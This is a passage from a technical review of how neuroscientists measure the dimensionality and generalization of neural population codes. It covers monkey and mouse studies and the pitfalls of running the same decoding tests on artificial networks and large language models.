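M is the number of conditions the area distinguishes, and σ is the spread of responses within a group. With 16 conditions in four groups with no spread, the limit is about 3. At σ = 1, the limit rises to 7.8. The measured values followed the predicted ones with a slope of 1.03, but the standard error was 0.28, so the two could still disagree by a fair amount.

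SD gave a different result. The researchers first merged conditions that a decoder couldn't tell apart in a given area, which left between 5 and 16 distinct conditions, with more in cognitive areas. They then tested 200 random dichotomies of these conditions on held-out trials and counted a dichotomy as decodable if accuracy was at least 65%. More than 90% of the dichotomies were decodable in nearly every area tested, including sensory areas.

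This is strong evidence that cortical areas don't arrange their conditions along a few additive axes, but two features of the method make high scores easier to reach. Merging removes the conditions that an area confuses, so an area that distinguishes only five can score as high as one that distinguishes all 16. The 65% cutoff is also less strict than true separability. No line can fully separate the diagonal split on the flat square, but a linear decoder that gets three of the four corners right still scores 75%. Many training procedures wouldn't find that solution, and noisy single trials make a cutoff close to 100% unrealistic, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

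Posani and colleagues also point out that a network with random connections and suitable settings tends to have high dimensionality before any learning, so a high SD doesn't show that evolution or experience shaped the area for flexibility. The final paper's title is more cautious than the preprint's. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, without the preprint's phrase "always high-dimensional".

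### Does dimensionality rise or fall towards prefrontal cortex?

A 2018 study in *PNAS* found the opposite gradient in monkeys, with dimensionality falling step by step from sensory to frontal areas. The animals sorted stimuli into categories by shape, direction of motion or colour while researchers recorded from six areas: visual areas V4 and MT, temporal cortex, parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields and lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in V4 and MT closely followed the visual input, while prefrontal activity mostly reflected the rule and the category.

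This fits a long-standing view of the cortex as a system for compression. Barrett and Miller (2026) describe the brain as reducing sensory signals to lower-dimensional ones that are more stable and relevant, with much of that reduction happening in the cortex. There is also some support from human brain imaging during many tasks, in which Ito and Murray (2022), *Multitask representations in the human cortex*, found that dimensionality fell from sensory to association areas. But imaging averages over very large numbers of neurons, so it may hide much of the mixed selectivity that raises dimensionality in single-neuron recordings.

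The choice of measure can account for part of the conflict. In the mouse recordings, PR rose along the hierarchy while SD stayed nearly flat, even though both were computed from the same neurons in the same task. But the measure in the monkey study fell along the hierarchy, and a different formula alone is unlikely to reverse the gradient.

The choice of conditions is a more likely explanation. Posani and colleagues used only two stimulus positions and two contrast levels, so there was little visual detail for later areas to discard. The other two variables, whisker movement and block, may reach cognitive areas more fully than sensory ones. An area that combines all four variables can then distinguish more conditions than one that mainly receives visual signals. The monkey study varied the visual input along three domains and required the animals to ignore much of that variation, which gives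 sensory areas more to represent than frontal ones. Mouse primary visual cortex was near the low end of the range with Posani and colleagues' 16 conditions, but it had around 1,000 dimensions when Stringer and colleagues showed 2,800 images. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* likewise found that dimensionality in that area changes systematically with the complexity of the stimulus.

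Experiments that keep the area and the measure fixed show that the task affects dimensionality in prefrontal cortex too. Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020, *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*) recorded from monkeys that learned which of two options was better rewarded. Dimensionality was higher in blocks where the monkeys learned the values of new objects than in blocks where they learned the values of actions.

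Training also changes the dimensionality of cortical activity. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), macaques saw a colour and then a shape, and a reward depended on the combination, as in the diagonal split of the square. The researchers recorded 376 neurons, starting with the first session. Prefrontal activity was high-dimensional and randomly mixed early in learning, and later became low-dimensional and selective for the rule. The task needs only one nonlinear axis, the one that separates the diagonals, so the population could lose the others and still carry the information needed for the task. In mice, *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning* found that dimensionality fell similarly with training in somatosensory cortex and one parietal area, but did not change in another parietal area.

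Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys had to remember any of 12 ordered pairs of objects and use them in two different tests, so they could discard fewer distinctions. These results suggest that a frontal area can have high or low dimensionality depending on what the animal is doing and how long it has practised. It is still unclear whether there is also a fixed gradient across the cortex. A good test would compute SD and PR for the same areas in one set of animals, first with finely varied stimuli and then with combinations of a few two-valued variables.

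### Several right answers for one recording

A more basic objection is that the question has no single answer. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares neural activity to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The sheet is intrinsically two-dimensional, because two numbers specify any position on it. The crane occupies three dimensions, so its embedding dimensionality is three. Both answers are correct, but reading text printed on the paper requires the flat version, and describing the wings requires the folded one.

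The same thing happens with grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, which fire in a regular pattern as the animal moves. PCA on the activity of more than 100 of these cells gives about six dimensions. A nonlinear method shows that the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This surface is two-dimensional, but its doughnut shape takes three dimensions, so two, three and six are all valid answers for the same recording. Perich worries that arguments over whether activity is "high" or "low" dimensional distract from the computations that neuroscientists want to understand.

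Perich replies that the definitions complement one another, provided researchers state which one they use and why. Embedding dimensionality is a good choice for linear decoding because a linear decoder can't unfold a curved surface. Suppose an animal runs along a 100-metre track. In one population, every neuron's rate rises in proportion to the distance from the start. In another, each of 100 neurons fires in its own metre of track. Position is a single number, so the activity is intrinsically one-dimensional in both cases. But a linear decoder can only divide the track at one point using the first population, whereas it can pick out any set of metres using the second. The measures based on linear decoders reflect this difference, which intrinsic dimensionality misses.

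Measured dimensionality also depends on which points are used. Posani and colleagues used one average response per condition. They note that the path activity follows over time within a single condition is usually low-dimensional, and they expect the same of their own recordings. The same neurons can therefore show high dimensionality across conditions and low dimensionality over time within one condition.

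None of these measures counts features in the dictionary-learning sense, because a population in superposition has more features than dimensions. The measures also don't identify the feature directions. Rotating the axes of activity space leaves the participation ratio unchanged, and without noise, any invertible linear mixing of the axes leaves the set of possible groupings unchanged.

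## Does a decoder work on conditions it was not trained on?

A variable can be decoded accurately even if the population codes it differently in every condition. Suppose a monkey sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. The activity might shift in the same direction from square to circle for both colours, or in unrelated directions for red and blue objects. A decoder trained on all four conditions can identify the shape in both cases, even on held-out trials. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to hold out whole conditions, for example by training the decoder on red objects and testing it on blue ones.

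### Learning shape from red objects

Three small populations show what can happen. The numbers in brackets are the firing rates of each population's neurons.

| | Additive code | One cell per condition | Reversing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.2) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.2) |
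| Shape decoder trained on all four conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on one colour, tested on the other | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the additive code, a decoder trained on red objects puts all its weight on neuron 1, which works equally well for blue objects. With one cell per condition, the decoder learns to compare neurons 1 and 2. Both are silent when the object is blue, so it performs at chance. In the reversing code, neuron 3 weakly signals circles of either colour. Neuron 1 responds five times as strongly, but it prefers circles among red objects and squares among blue ones. A decoder trained on red objects relies mostly on neuron 1, so it gets every blue object wrong.

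Reversals also occur in real recordings. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a linear decoder to report whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 on the position of prey the person had chosen, but 0.32 on the position of prey the person had not chosen. Reversing its answers for the unchosen prey would have made it right 68% of the time. The population encoded the positions of both kinds of prey along related axes, but with left and right reversed for the unchosen prey.

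### Cross-condition generalization performance

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general measure, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). With eight conditions, the calculation is as follows.

1. Choose a balanced dichotomy, which puts four conditions on each side.
2. Set aside one condition from each side and train a linear decoder on trials from the other six.
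3. Test the decoder on trials from the two conditions set aside.
4. Repeat this for all 4 × 4 = 16 choices of test conditions and average the scores.

A decoder's score depends on how many conditions it is trained on. In the additive code above, a decoder trained only on red squares and blue circles cannot separate shape from colour. Its boundary passes through the other two conditions, so it performs at chance on them even though the code is perfectly orderly. If three binary variables place eight conditions at the corners of a box, training on three conditions per side removes this ambiguity, and without noise the decoder succeeds on all 16 splits. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* instead trains on two conditions per side, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 splits, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Bernardi and colleagues.

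Averaging across splits can also hide reversals. A CCGP of 0.5 could mean that the decoder performs at chance on every split, or that it performs well above chance on some splits and well below chance on others.

### The parallelism score

The parallelism score (PS) measures the geometry directly, without training a decoder. The researcher pairs each condition on one side of the dichotomy with a condition on the other side and draws a vector between their average responses, scaled to length 1:

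vᵢ = (fᵢ⁺ − fᵢ⁻) / |fᵢ⁺ − fᵢ⁻|

Here fᵢ⁺ and fᵢ⁻ are the average population responses to the two conditions in pair i. Eight conditions give four such vectors and six angles between them. The researcher averages the cosines of the six angles, repeats this for all 24 ways of pairing the conditions, and takes the highest average as the PS. This avoids deciding in advance which conditions belong together, but it inflates the score, so the researcher needs to compare the PS with shuffled data. In the three small populations, the PS for shape is 1, 0 and −0.92.

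A high PS usually predicts a high CCGP, but not always. Suppose the four conditions lie at (0, 0) for red squares, (1, 0) for red circles, (2, 1) for blue squares and (3, 1) for blue circles. The direction from square to circle is the same for both colours, so the PS is 1. But changing the colour from red to blue moves the activity two units along the shape direction, so a decoder trained on red objects, with its threshold at 0.5 on that axis, labels every blue object a circle. Bernardi and colleagues point out that generalization requires each variable's direction to be consistent and the directions of different variables to be roughly perpendicular. The PS also doesn't account for noise, which can tilt a trained decoder away from the line between the averages.

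### Context in three areas of the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to recordings from two monkeys that had learned to switch between two sets of rules. On each trial a monkey saw one of four fractal images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a liquid reward for two of the images and nothing for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without warning. The correct action switched for every image, and the reward switched for two of them.

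Each set of rules is a context. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which differ in context, correct action and value (whether a correct response earns a reward). The monkeys treated the rules as a set. After a switch, they usually got the first image wrong, but then performed above chance on the other images the first time they saw them under the new rules.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). The researchers combined the neurons into pseudo-populations and tested all 35 balanced dichotomies in two 900-millisecond windows. The earlier window ended before any visual response to the new image could begin, so its conditions were those of the previous trial.

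| Area | SD before the image | SD after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| DLPFC | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| ACC | 0.74 | 0.88 |

In the earlier window, a decoder could separate most of the 35 dichotomies in every area, but very few had a CCGP above chance. Context and value were above chance in all three areas, and action was above chance in the two cortical areas. In the hippocampus, action was decodable, but the decoder did not generalize across conditions. CCGP therefore distinguishes a few variables from the many that are decodable, which SD cannot do.

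After the image appeared, value and action generalized in all three areas, but context did not generalize in the DLPFC. An ordinary decoder tested on held-out trials identified the context there with an accuracy of about 0.9, while the CCGP for context was at chance. Before the image, the ACC had about the same decoding accuracy for context, but a CCGP of about 0.8. A decoding accuracy of 0.9 therefore doesn't show whether a context direction carries over to new conditions.

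The task may explain the change in the DLPFC. Each image required opposite actions in the two contexts, so the monkeys had to combine image and context to choose correctly. If neurons mixed the two nonlinearly, the context would have a different direction for each image, as in the population with one cell per condition. Bernardi and colleagues consider this explanation likely, but they recorded too few neurons to isolate the brief period in which the monkeys decided, and their time window also included activity from after the decision.

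### Random points and a perfect box

To test whether a CCGP was above chance, Bernardi and colleagues compared it with the CCGP of randomized data. They moved the average response to each condition to a random position, keeping the total variance across conditions the same. They also kept the shape of the noise around each average, but rotated it separately for each condition. Shuffling the condition labels would have removed nearly all information about the conditions, so a CCGP higher than in shuffled data might show only that the conditions produce different responses.

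A decoder can typically read context from these random arrangements. Their CCGP averages 0.5, although with only eight points some directions line up by luck. The researchers used the spread of scores across many random arrangements to set the range expected by chance. A CCGP above that range is evidence that the conditions are arranged in an orderly way, as well as being distinguishable.

The other comparison was a perfectly factorized code, in which the eight conditions lie at the corners of a box whose three perpendicular axes are context, value and action. Such a code generalizes well, but a plane can separate only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies of the corners. Three of these divide the corners by a single variable, and the other four each group one corner with its three neighbours.

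Bernardi and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the box's edges until simulated data matched the measured CCGP of the three variables. For each area and window, the measured SD was higher than in any of 100 simulations, by more than ten times the spread of the simulated values. The recorded activity was therefore more orderly than a set of random points, but a decoder could separate more groupings of the conditions than a box would allow. The conclusion that the activity did not form a box depends partly on the simulated noise, which was equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise of real neurons.

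### Error trials

The researchers next asked whether the geometry was different when the monkeys made mistakes. They trained decoders on correct trials, using the window before the image, and tested them on held-out correct trials and on error trials. The table shows how much lower the context scores were on error trials, with an uncertainty of one standard deviation.

| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding |
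|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| DLPFC | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| ACC | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The drop in CCGP on error trials was significant in every area, while the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant in any. But ordinary decoding may have fallen just as much, because in both cortical areas the two drops were almost the same size and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain. These results therefore don't establish that the monkeys' neurons still carried the context on error trials in a less general form.

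When errors occurred in Rigotti and colleagues' recall task, the interactions between variables weakened, whereas here the direction that context shares across conditions became less reliable. The geometry that accompanies correct performance may well depend on what the task requires.

The monkeys had also practised all eight conditions many times, so the test conditions were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that CCGP predicts how an animal would handle a truly new situation, and suggest an experiment to check this. After learning the task, the monkey would see a new cue for each context, paired with only three of that context's four conditions. If the shared direction guides behaviour, the monkey should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth condition.

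### Separating conditions or generalizing across them

Codes that let a decoder separate conditions into many different groupings tend to generalize poorly to new conditions. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) attributes this trade-off to the way neurons mix variables. If the mixing is linear, each variable keeps the same direction whatever the values of the others, so a decoder trained in one context works in another. Nonlinear mixing makes more groupings separable but changes each variable's direction from one condition to the next. Ostojic and Fusi place random patterns at one end of this range, a one-dimensional code for the required output at the other, and factorized codes in between.

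Noise creates a related trade-off, which Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analyzed in 2013 with simulated neurons that mixed two sources of input through random connections. Neurons that responded to a smaller fraction of inputs separated similar inputs better, but their responses to noisy versions of the same input differed more. In the realistic cases they examined, the best fraction was close to 0.1. They used "generalization" to mean giving the same response despite noise, which is what holding out trials tests. A population with an unrelated pattern for every condition can pass that test if the noise is small, but it will still fail on held-out conditions.

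The trade-off isn't absolute. If we add a third neuron to the additive code for shape and colour, and it fires at rate h for blue circles only, one corner of the square lifts, as in the earlier example. A decoder can then separate red squares and blue circles from the other two conditions. The table shows how the size of the lift affects both abilities when there is no noise.

| Lift h | Shape decoder trained on one colour, tested on the other | PS for shape | Distance from each corner to the plane that separates the diagonals |
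|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | no such plane |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.995 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The diagonal grouping tolerates almost five times as much noise at a lift of 0.5 as at 0.1, and the shape decoder still works for both colours. Generalization begins to fail when the lift exceeds 1. A decoder trained on blue objects then gives the third neuron so much weight that it classifies red circles, for which that neuron is silent, as squares.

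Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of such distortions leaves both CCGP and SD high. Their recordings fall in this range, as do the small artificial networks they trained for comparison. A code can score high on both if the shared directions are large, the interactions are smaller, and the noise is smaller still.

### How generalization develops with training

Bernardi and colleagues recorded only after the monkeys had mastered the task, so they could not see how the geometry arose. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed its development. In the first experiment, described earlier, a blue or green cue determined which of two shapes was rewarded. The researchers then introduced a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, which signalled the same two rules. They again recorded from the first session onward, collecting 356 neurons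 over the course of training. In this task, the context is the rule that the colour indicates.

An ordinary decoder identified the context about equally well at the beginning and end of training. But a decoder trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other improved significantly, from slightly above chance to about the same accuracy as the ordinary decoder. Single neurons showed the same change. The correlation between their context preferences for the two pairs rose from −0.15, which was not significantly different from zero, to 0.37. These measurements come from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming, so reward expectation can't explain the result.

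As context coding became more general, decoders became worse at telling the old colours from the new ones, and SD fell. Prefrontal activity had thus shifted along the trade-off, from separating conditions towards generalizing. But the electrodes moved before every session, so the recordings at each stage come from different neurons and don't show how any one cell changed.

The variables developed at different speeds. From the earliest stage, the coding of the reward-predicting combination of colour and shape generalized across the colour pairs. The researchers attribute this to using the same shapes with both pairs. That explanation is incomplete, because the coding of shape itself became more consistent only with training, as its correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.48. In discussing the first experiment, the researchers also raise the possibility of a general signal for expected reward.

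The monkeys also benefited from their earlier training before context coding had fully aligned, so this early benefit didn't require a fully shared context direction. They could end a trial early by looking away, and in their first three sessions with the new colours they did so more selectively on unrewarded trials than in their first three sessions with the old colours.

SD fell in the 2026 study but was high in Bernardi and colleagues' fully trained monkeys. As with Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys, task demands may explain the difference. The monkeys in the 2026 study never needed to know which pair a colour came from, while Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had to keep track of both image and context. Recording from the first session onward in a task with reversals like theirs would show whether SD stays high when the animal still needs the distinctions.

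## Can the same tests be run unchanged on a model?

The software for these tests takes a matrix of responses and a list of condition labels, so it runs on an artificial network's responses just as it does on firing rates. The scores can also be interpreted in small networks with known training tasks, but in a large model some of them can reach the maximum for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

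### Small networks with known variables

Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The eight digits served as conditions, and the many handwritten versions of each digit served as trials. The researchers used 48,128 images for training and 8,011 for testing, then analyzed the second hidden layer with almost the same procedure as for the monkeys.

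All 35 balanced dichotomies of the digits were decodable, with an SD of 0.96. Only parity and magnitude, the two variables the network had learned to report, had a CCGP above chance. The pixels don't group the digits this way, apart from accidental likenesses such as that between 1 and 7, so the shared directions came from training. This is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew in advance which variables CCGP should pick out, which nobody knows for a cortical area.

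They also used reinforcement learning to train networks on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of runs, a decoder trained to read context from the last layer under some conditions also worked under others, although context was not explicit in the input or the output. Other runs produced different geometries, so a result from one trained network may not hold for another.

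In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) asked how many tasks a network must learn before its code generalizes. Their stimuli varied along five continuous variables. One network scrambled these variables into a sparse code, with about 4% of units active for any stimulus and a participation ratio of about 190. A second network received this code and learned to classify the stimuli in tasks that each divided the five-dimensional space with a random plane. To adapt CCGP to continuous variables, the researchers then trained a decoder on one half of the space and tested it on the other.

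On the scrambled code, the decoder's accuracy fell sharply in the half it had not seen. When the second network learned one task, its last hidden layer shrank to little more than a single axis, which encoded the answer to that task. With two tasks, an orderly two-dimensional code began to appear, and with at least as many tasks as variables, decoding generalized for all five variables. Any network that learns many related tasks should therefore have a high CCGP, so finding one in a language model would be weak evidence of a special resemblance to the brain.

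*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) compared two monkeys with 80 recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another. On each trial, one of four cues (two rectangles and two squares) told the monkey either to repeat its previous choice or to switch. The monkeys were equally accurate, but their prefrontal activity differed while the cue was on the screen. In one monkey, the cue's shape had the highest CCGP and the rule's CCGP was at chance. The reverse was true in the other. This difference led the researchers to re-examine the reaction times, which depended on shape in the first monkey and on the rule in the second.

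All 80 networks reached at least 90% accuracy, but some needed far more training than others. The longer a network had trained, the less its CCGP favoured shape over rule (a correlation of −0.48). Networks that favoured shape also tended to have reaction times that depended on shape (0.39). The second monkey had also needed longer training, which is consistent with the pattern in the networks, but two animals can't establish a correlation. Among the networks, training length accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in CCGP.

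The researchers had built random noise into these networks and tested each one on 10,000 fresh trials, so the neuroscience methods needed little adapting.

### Identical responses to identical inputs

A language model normally has no such noise. If it receives the same text twice, its activations are the same apart from tiny rounding differences, and any randomness in its choice of the next word comes afterwards. If a researcher runs each of 24 prompts ten times and holds out two runs of each, the held-out vectors are copies of the training vectors, so the test score equals the training score. Cross-validated PCA fails in the same way. When the responses to two presentations are identical, the covariance between them equals the total variance, and the method reduces to ordinary PCA.

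A common shuffle test can be misleading. If the researcher shuffles the labels across individual runs, copies of the same vector receive conflicting labels, and the decoder scores about 50%. The true grouping scores 100%, which looks highly significant by comparison, but any other grouping of the 24 prompts might look just as significant. Shuffling the labels of whole conditions would reveal this.

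### When every grouping succeeds

Let P be the number of conditions and N the number of units. A linear decoder has N weights and a threshold, so the researcher can adjust N + 1 numbers. Suppose the decoder must give exactly yᵢ = +1 for each "yes" condition and −1 for each "no" condition. That makes P equations, one for each condition i:

w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + w_N xᵢ_N − θ = yᵢ

The points are in general position if no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. If they are, and P is at most N + 1, these equations have a solution for every choice of labels, so every grouping is separable. With more conditions than that, the number of separable groupings is

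2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the figure for the square.

Rigotti and colleagues' memory task has 24 conditions. In a model layer with 4,096 units, a decoder can implement all 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 groupings of these conditions, because 24 is far below 4,097. If the input has separate units for the task, the first object and the second object, its 24 points span only seven axes, but a wide layer of random weights followed by a rectifier is enough to put them in general position. An untrained network therefore gets the same perfect score as a trained one.

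Taking a smaller sample of units barely helps:

| Units | Separable groupings of 24 conditions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | all 16,777,216 |
| 237 | all |
| 23 | all |
| 22 | all but two |
| 11 | half |

The monkey recordings, with 237 neurons, also fall well inside the bound. Real neurons' average rates are almost never exactly additive, so without noise the 24 averages would have been separable in every way, whatever the neurons coded. The result was informative because the decoders were tested on noisy held-out trials, where simulated pure neurons performed far worse.

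CCGP doesn't reach its maximum automatically, because the bound covers only the conditions in the decoder's training set. But it too can mislead when there is no noise. Consider three units with these responses:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 mainly signals the shape of red objects, and unit 2 mainly signals the shape of blue ones. The two shape directions have a cosine of only 0.2. Without noise, a decoder trained on either colour still classifies both objects of the other colour correctly, so the CCGP is 100%. A point counts as correct even if it is barely on the right side of the plane. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every unit, the same decoder scores 84% on its training colour and 58% on the other.

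The parallelism score avoids part of the problem because it uses only the average response to each condition. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies its simplest form, the cosine between the shape directions for red and blue objects. Under mild assumptions, this cosine predicts how well a probe (the usual term for a decoder in interpretability research) trained on one colour works on the other.

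The range of cosines expected by chance still depends on the size of the layer. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√N, which is 0.065 for 237 units and 0.016 for 4,096. If a few axes hold most of the variance, the participation ratio replaces N, so a ratio of 100 gives a typical cosine of 0.1 even in the larger layer. A cosine of 0.1 could therefore be far outside the chance range in one layer but within it in another of the same width.

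### Substitutes for trial noise

The simplest substitute is to treat different stimuli from the same condition as separate trials, as Bernardi and colleagues did with the digits. For the memory task, a researcher could write each of the 24 conditions in 50 different wordings and hold some of them out. This assumes that the wordings differ only in ways the code ought to ignore. The researcher also controls the amount of noise by choosing the stimuli. Fifty passages from different books vary far more than 50 versions of one template, so SD will be lower for the passages.

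When the model's responses vary because the stimulus changes, its decoding scores have a different meaning from those in cortex, where a neuron's response varies even when the stimulus stays the same. To compare the two directly, the researcher would have to show the animal the same varied stimuli.

Another option is to add artificial noise to the model's activations. The ratio of noise to signal has to match the recordings, rather than the absolute size of the noise, because model activations have no natural scale. In many networks, multiplying one layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but makes a fixed amount of noise ten times smaller relative to the signal.

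If noise is independent across units, a layer of 4,096 equally informative units has about 4.2 times the signal-to-noise ratio of 237 neurons, even when the noise in each unit perfectly matches that of a neuron. Adding shared noise would shrink this advantage, but the right amount can't be estimated from pseudo-populations.

Even with well-matched noise, the test may not be fair. Fascianelli and colleagues' networks were trained with noise and had to become accurate in spite of it. Training a language model without noise does not reward codes that withstand it, so a low score may reflect a weakness that has no effect when the model runs normally.

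Subsampling the layer to the recorded number of neurons removes the advantage of averaging over more units. It can't replace adding noise, because 23 noiseless units already separate everything, as the table above shows. It is also valid only if a random set of model units is comparable to the set of neurons an electrode happens to reach.

In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, it isn't clear what should count as a unit. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Rotating the axes of this stream, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the model's behaviour the same, so its coordinates have no special status. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used three definitions of a unit when they looked for orientation tuning in vision transformers: raw coordinates, neurons inside the layers, and the features of a sparse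 autoencoder. A population measure that samples coordinates at random depends on the choice of axes, though one that uses every coordinate may not. Sampling random directions instead would avoid favouring one set of axes.

### Near-copies in the test set

When stimuli serve as trials, test data can leak into training in new ways. Suppose a researcher takes 50 words from each of 100 documents and labels each document "yes" or "no" by coin toss. If 80% of the words are randomly assigned to training, the training set will contain about 40 other words from a typical test word's document. A decoder trained on a layer of 4,096 units can then learn to recognise the 100 documents and score far above 50% on meaningless labels. If the researcher keeps all the words of each document on the same side of the split, accuracy falls to chance.

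The same applies to altered copies of an image. *DiRGeo* (2026), which studies how features in image encoders change as a picture's appearance changes, uses 8,000 source images for training and 2,000 others for evaluation. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probes language models for geometric relations in sketches. One of its tasks uses many pairs of elements from each sketch, and it likewise keeps all pairs from the same sketch on one side of the split.

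Splitting by source doesn't help if the source also determines the label. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) first found that probes could distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in a model's activations with perfect accuracy. But the examples of each kind came from different datasets with different formats, and accuracy fell to chance once the analysis controlled for format. When each kind of reasoning has its own format, controlling for format may also remove real differences between the kinds. A stronger design would use examples of every kind in several formats, with the probe trained on some formats and tested on the others, as CCGP does with conditions.

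Choosing units is another source of leakage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) searched language models for single neurons that respond to particular concepts. In one representative model, the best neurons' responses to their concepts differed from their other responses by about six standard deviations. On data not used to choose the neurons, the gap was about two standard deviations, and for several concepts it was smaller than for made-up control concepts. With thousands of units to choose from, some will fit any small sample well. Mohan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by repeating the selection inside their shuffle test. They kept each unit's best result from five spatial frequencies, so they also took the best of five after every shuffle.

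### Untrained networks as a baseline

A shuffle test shows whether the labels are related to the activity, but not whether training created the relation. To test that, the researcher needs to run the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If the untrained network also has an SD of 1, the trained network's SD is not evidence of learning.

The baseline is just as important for CCGP, because a random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. In Fascianelli and colleagues' networks, the input coded the shape and colour of the cue with separate units, and the first stage had random weights that never changed. Shape still generalized well after this stage. The networks that learned fastest kept much of this shape coding, although shape was irrelevant to the task. Without the untrained comparison, one could easily attribute their high CCGP for shape to learning.

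An untrained network is an imperfect control because training also changes the overall scale and spread of the activity. A useful second baseline is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their distribution but removes their arrangement. *Decodable but Not Actionable* uses random networks and also trains classifiers directly on the numbers that describe each sketch. If these classifiers do as well as the probe, the variable was already easy to read from the input.

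### CCGP in large language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied most of the monkey analysis to 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Zeng and Wang rewrote the reversal task as text. Each trial gave the model one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and the model had to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $25 or $5. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers all reversed without warning. The task had eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies, as in the monkey study.

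Each model completed 30 sessions of up to 320 trials, with the session's full history in its prompt. The researchers sorted the sessions by behaviour. In "inference-present" sessions, after making an error following a reversal, the model answered the next new word correctly more often than chance. It had therefore applied the reversal to words it had not yet seen under the new rules.

Different positions in a session served as trials, so the same word appeared after different histories. The researchers joined the activations from all the intermediate layers, used PCA to keep 95% of the variance, and drew 15 correct trials per condition. They then measured how well a context decoder trained on one pair of words worked on another pair:

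| Measure | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|
| Context, ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context, CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context, parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identity, CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 |

Context coding was more general in the sessions with inference, while word identity was near the maximum in both groups of sessions. This comparison is credible because both groups went through the same procedure. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the researchers drew some trials more than once when a condition had fewer than 15. In ordinary decoding, copies of one trial could then land in both the training and test sets.

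Holding out whole conditions prevents this kind of copying, but neighbouring trials still have almost the same text history and usually belong to the same context. A decoder might therefore identify which part of the session a held-out word came from and infer the context from that. Slow drift creates a similar problem in cortical recordings, and holding out whole blocks of trials would be the remedy in both cases.

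Just before each word appeared, ordinary decoding and CCGP for context were both near 0.90 even in the sessions without inference, which also weakens the link between geometry and behaviour. Having a general context code was therefore not enough to make the model use it. Zeng and Wang suggest that the written history makes the context available early. A monkey has to remember the last few trials, whereas the model still has them in its prompt.

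### Experiments that only a model allows

A model also removes some obstacles that neuroscientists face. Researchers can observe every unit at once, so they don't need to build pseudo-populations or guess at missing noise correlations. They could also skip the step in which Bernardi and colleagues put each neuron on a common scale. Ostojic and Fusi point out that the connections are visible too, which is rarely the case in animal experiments.

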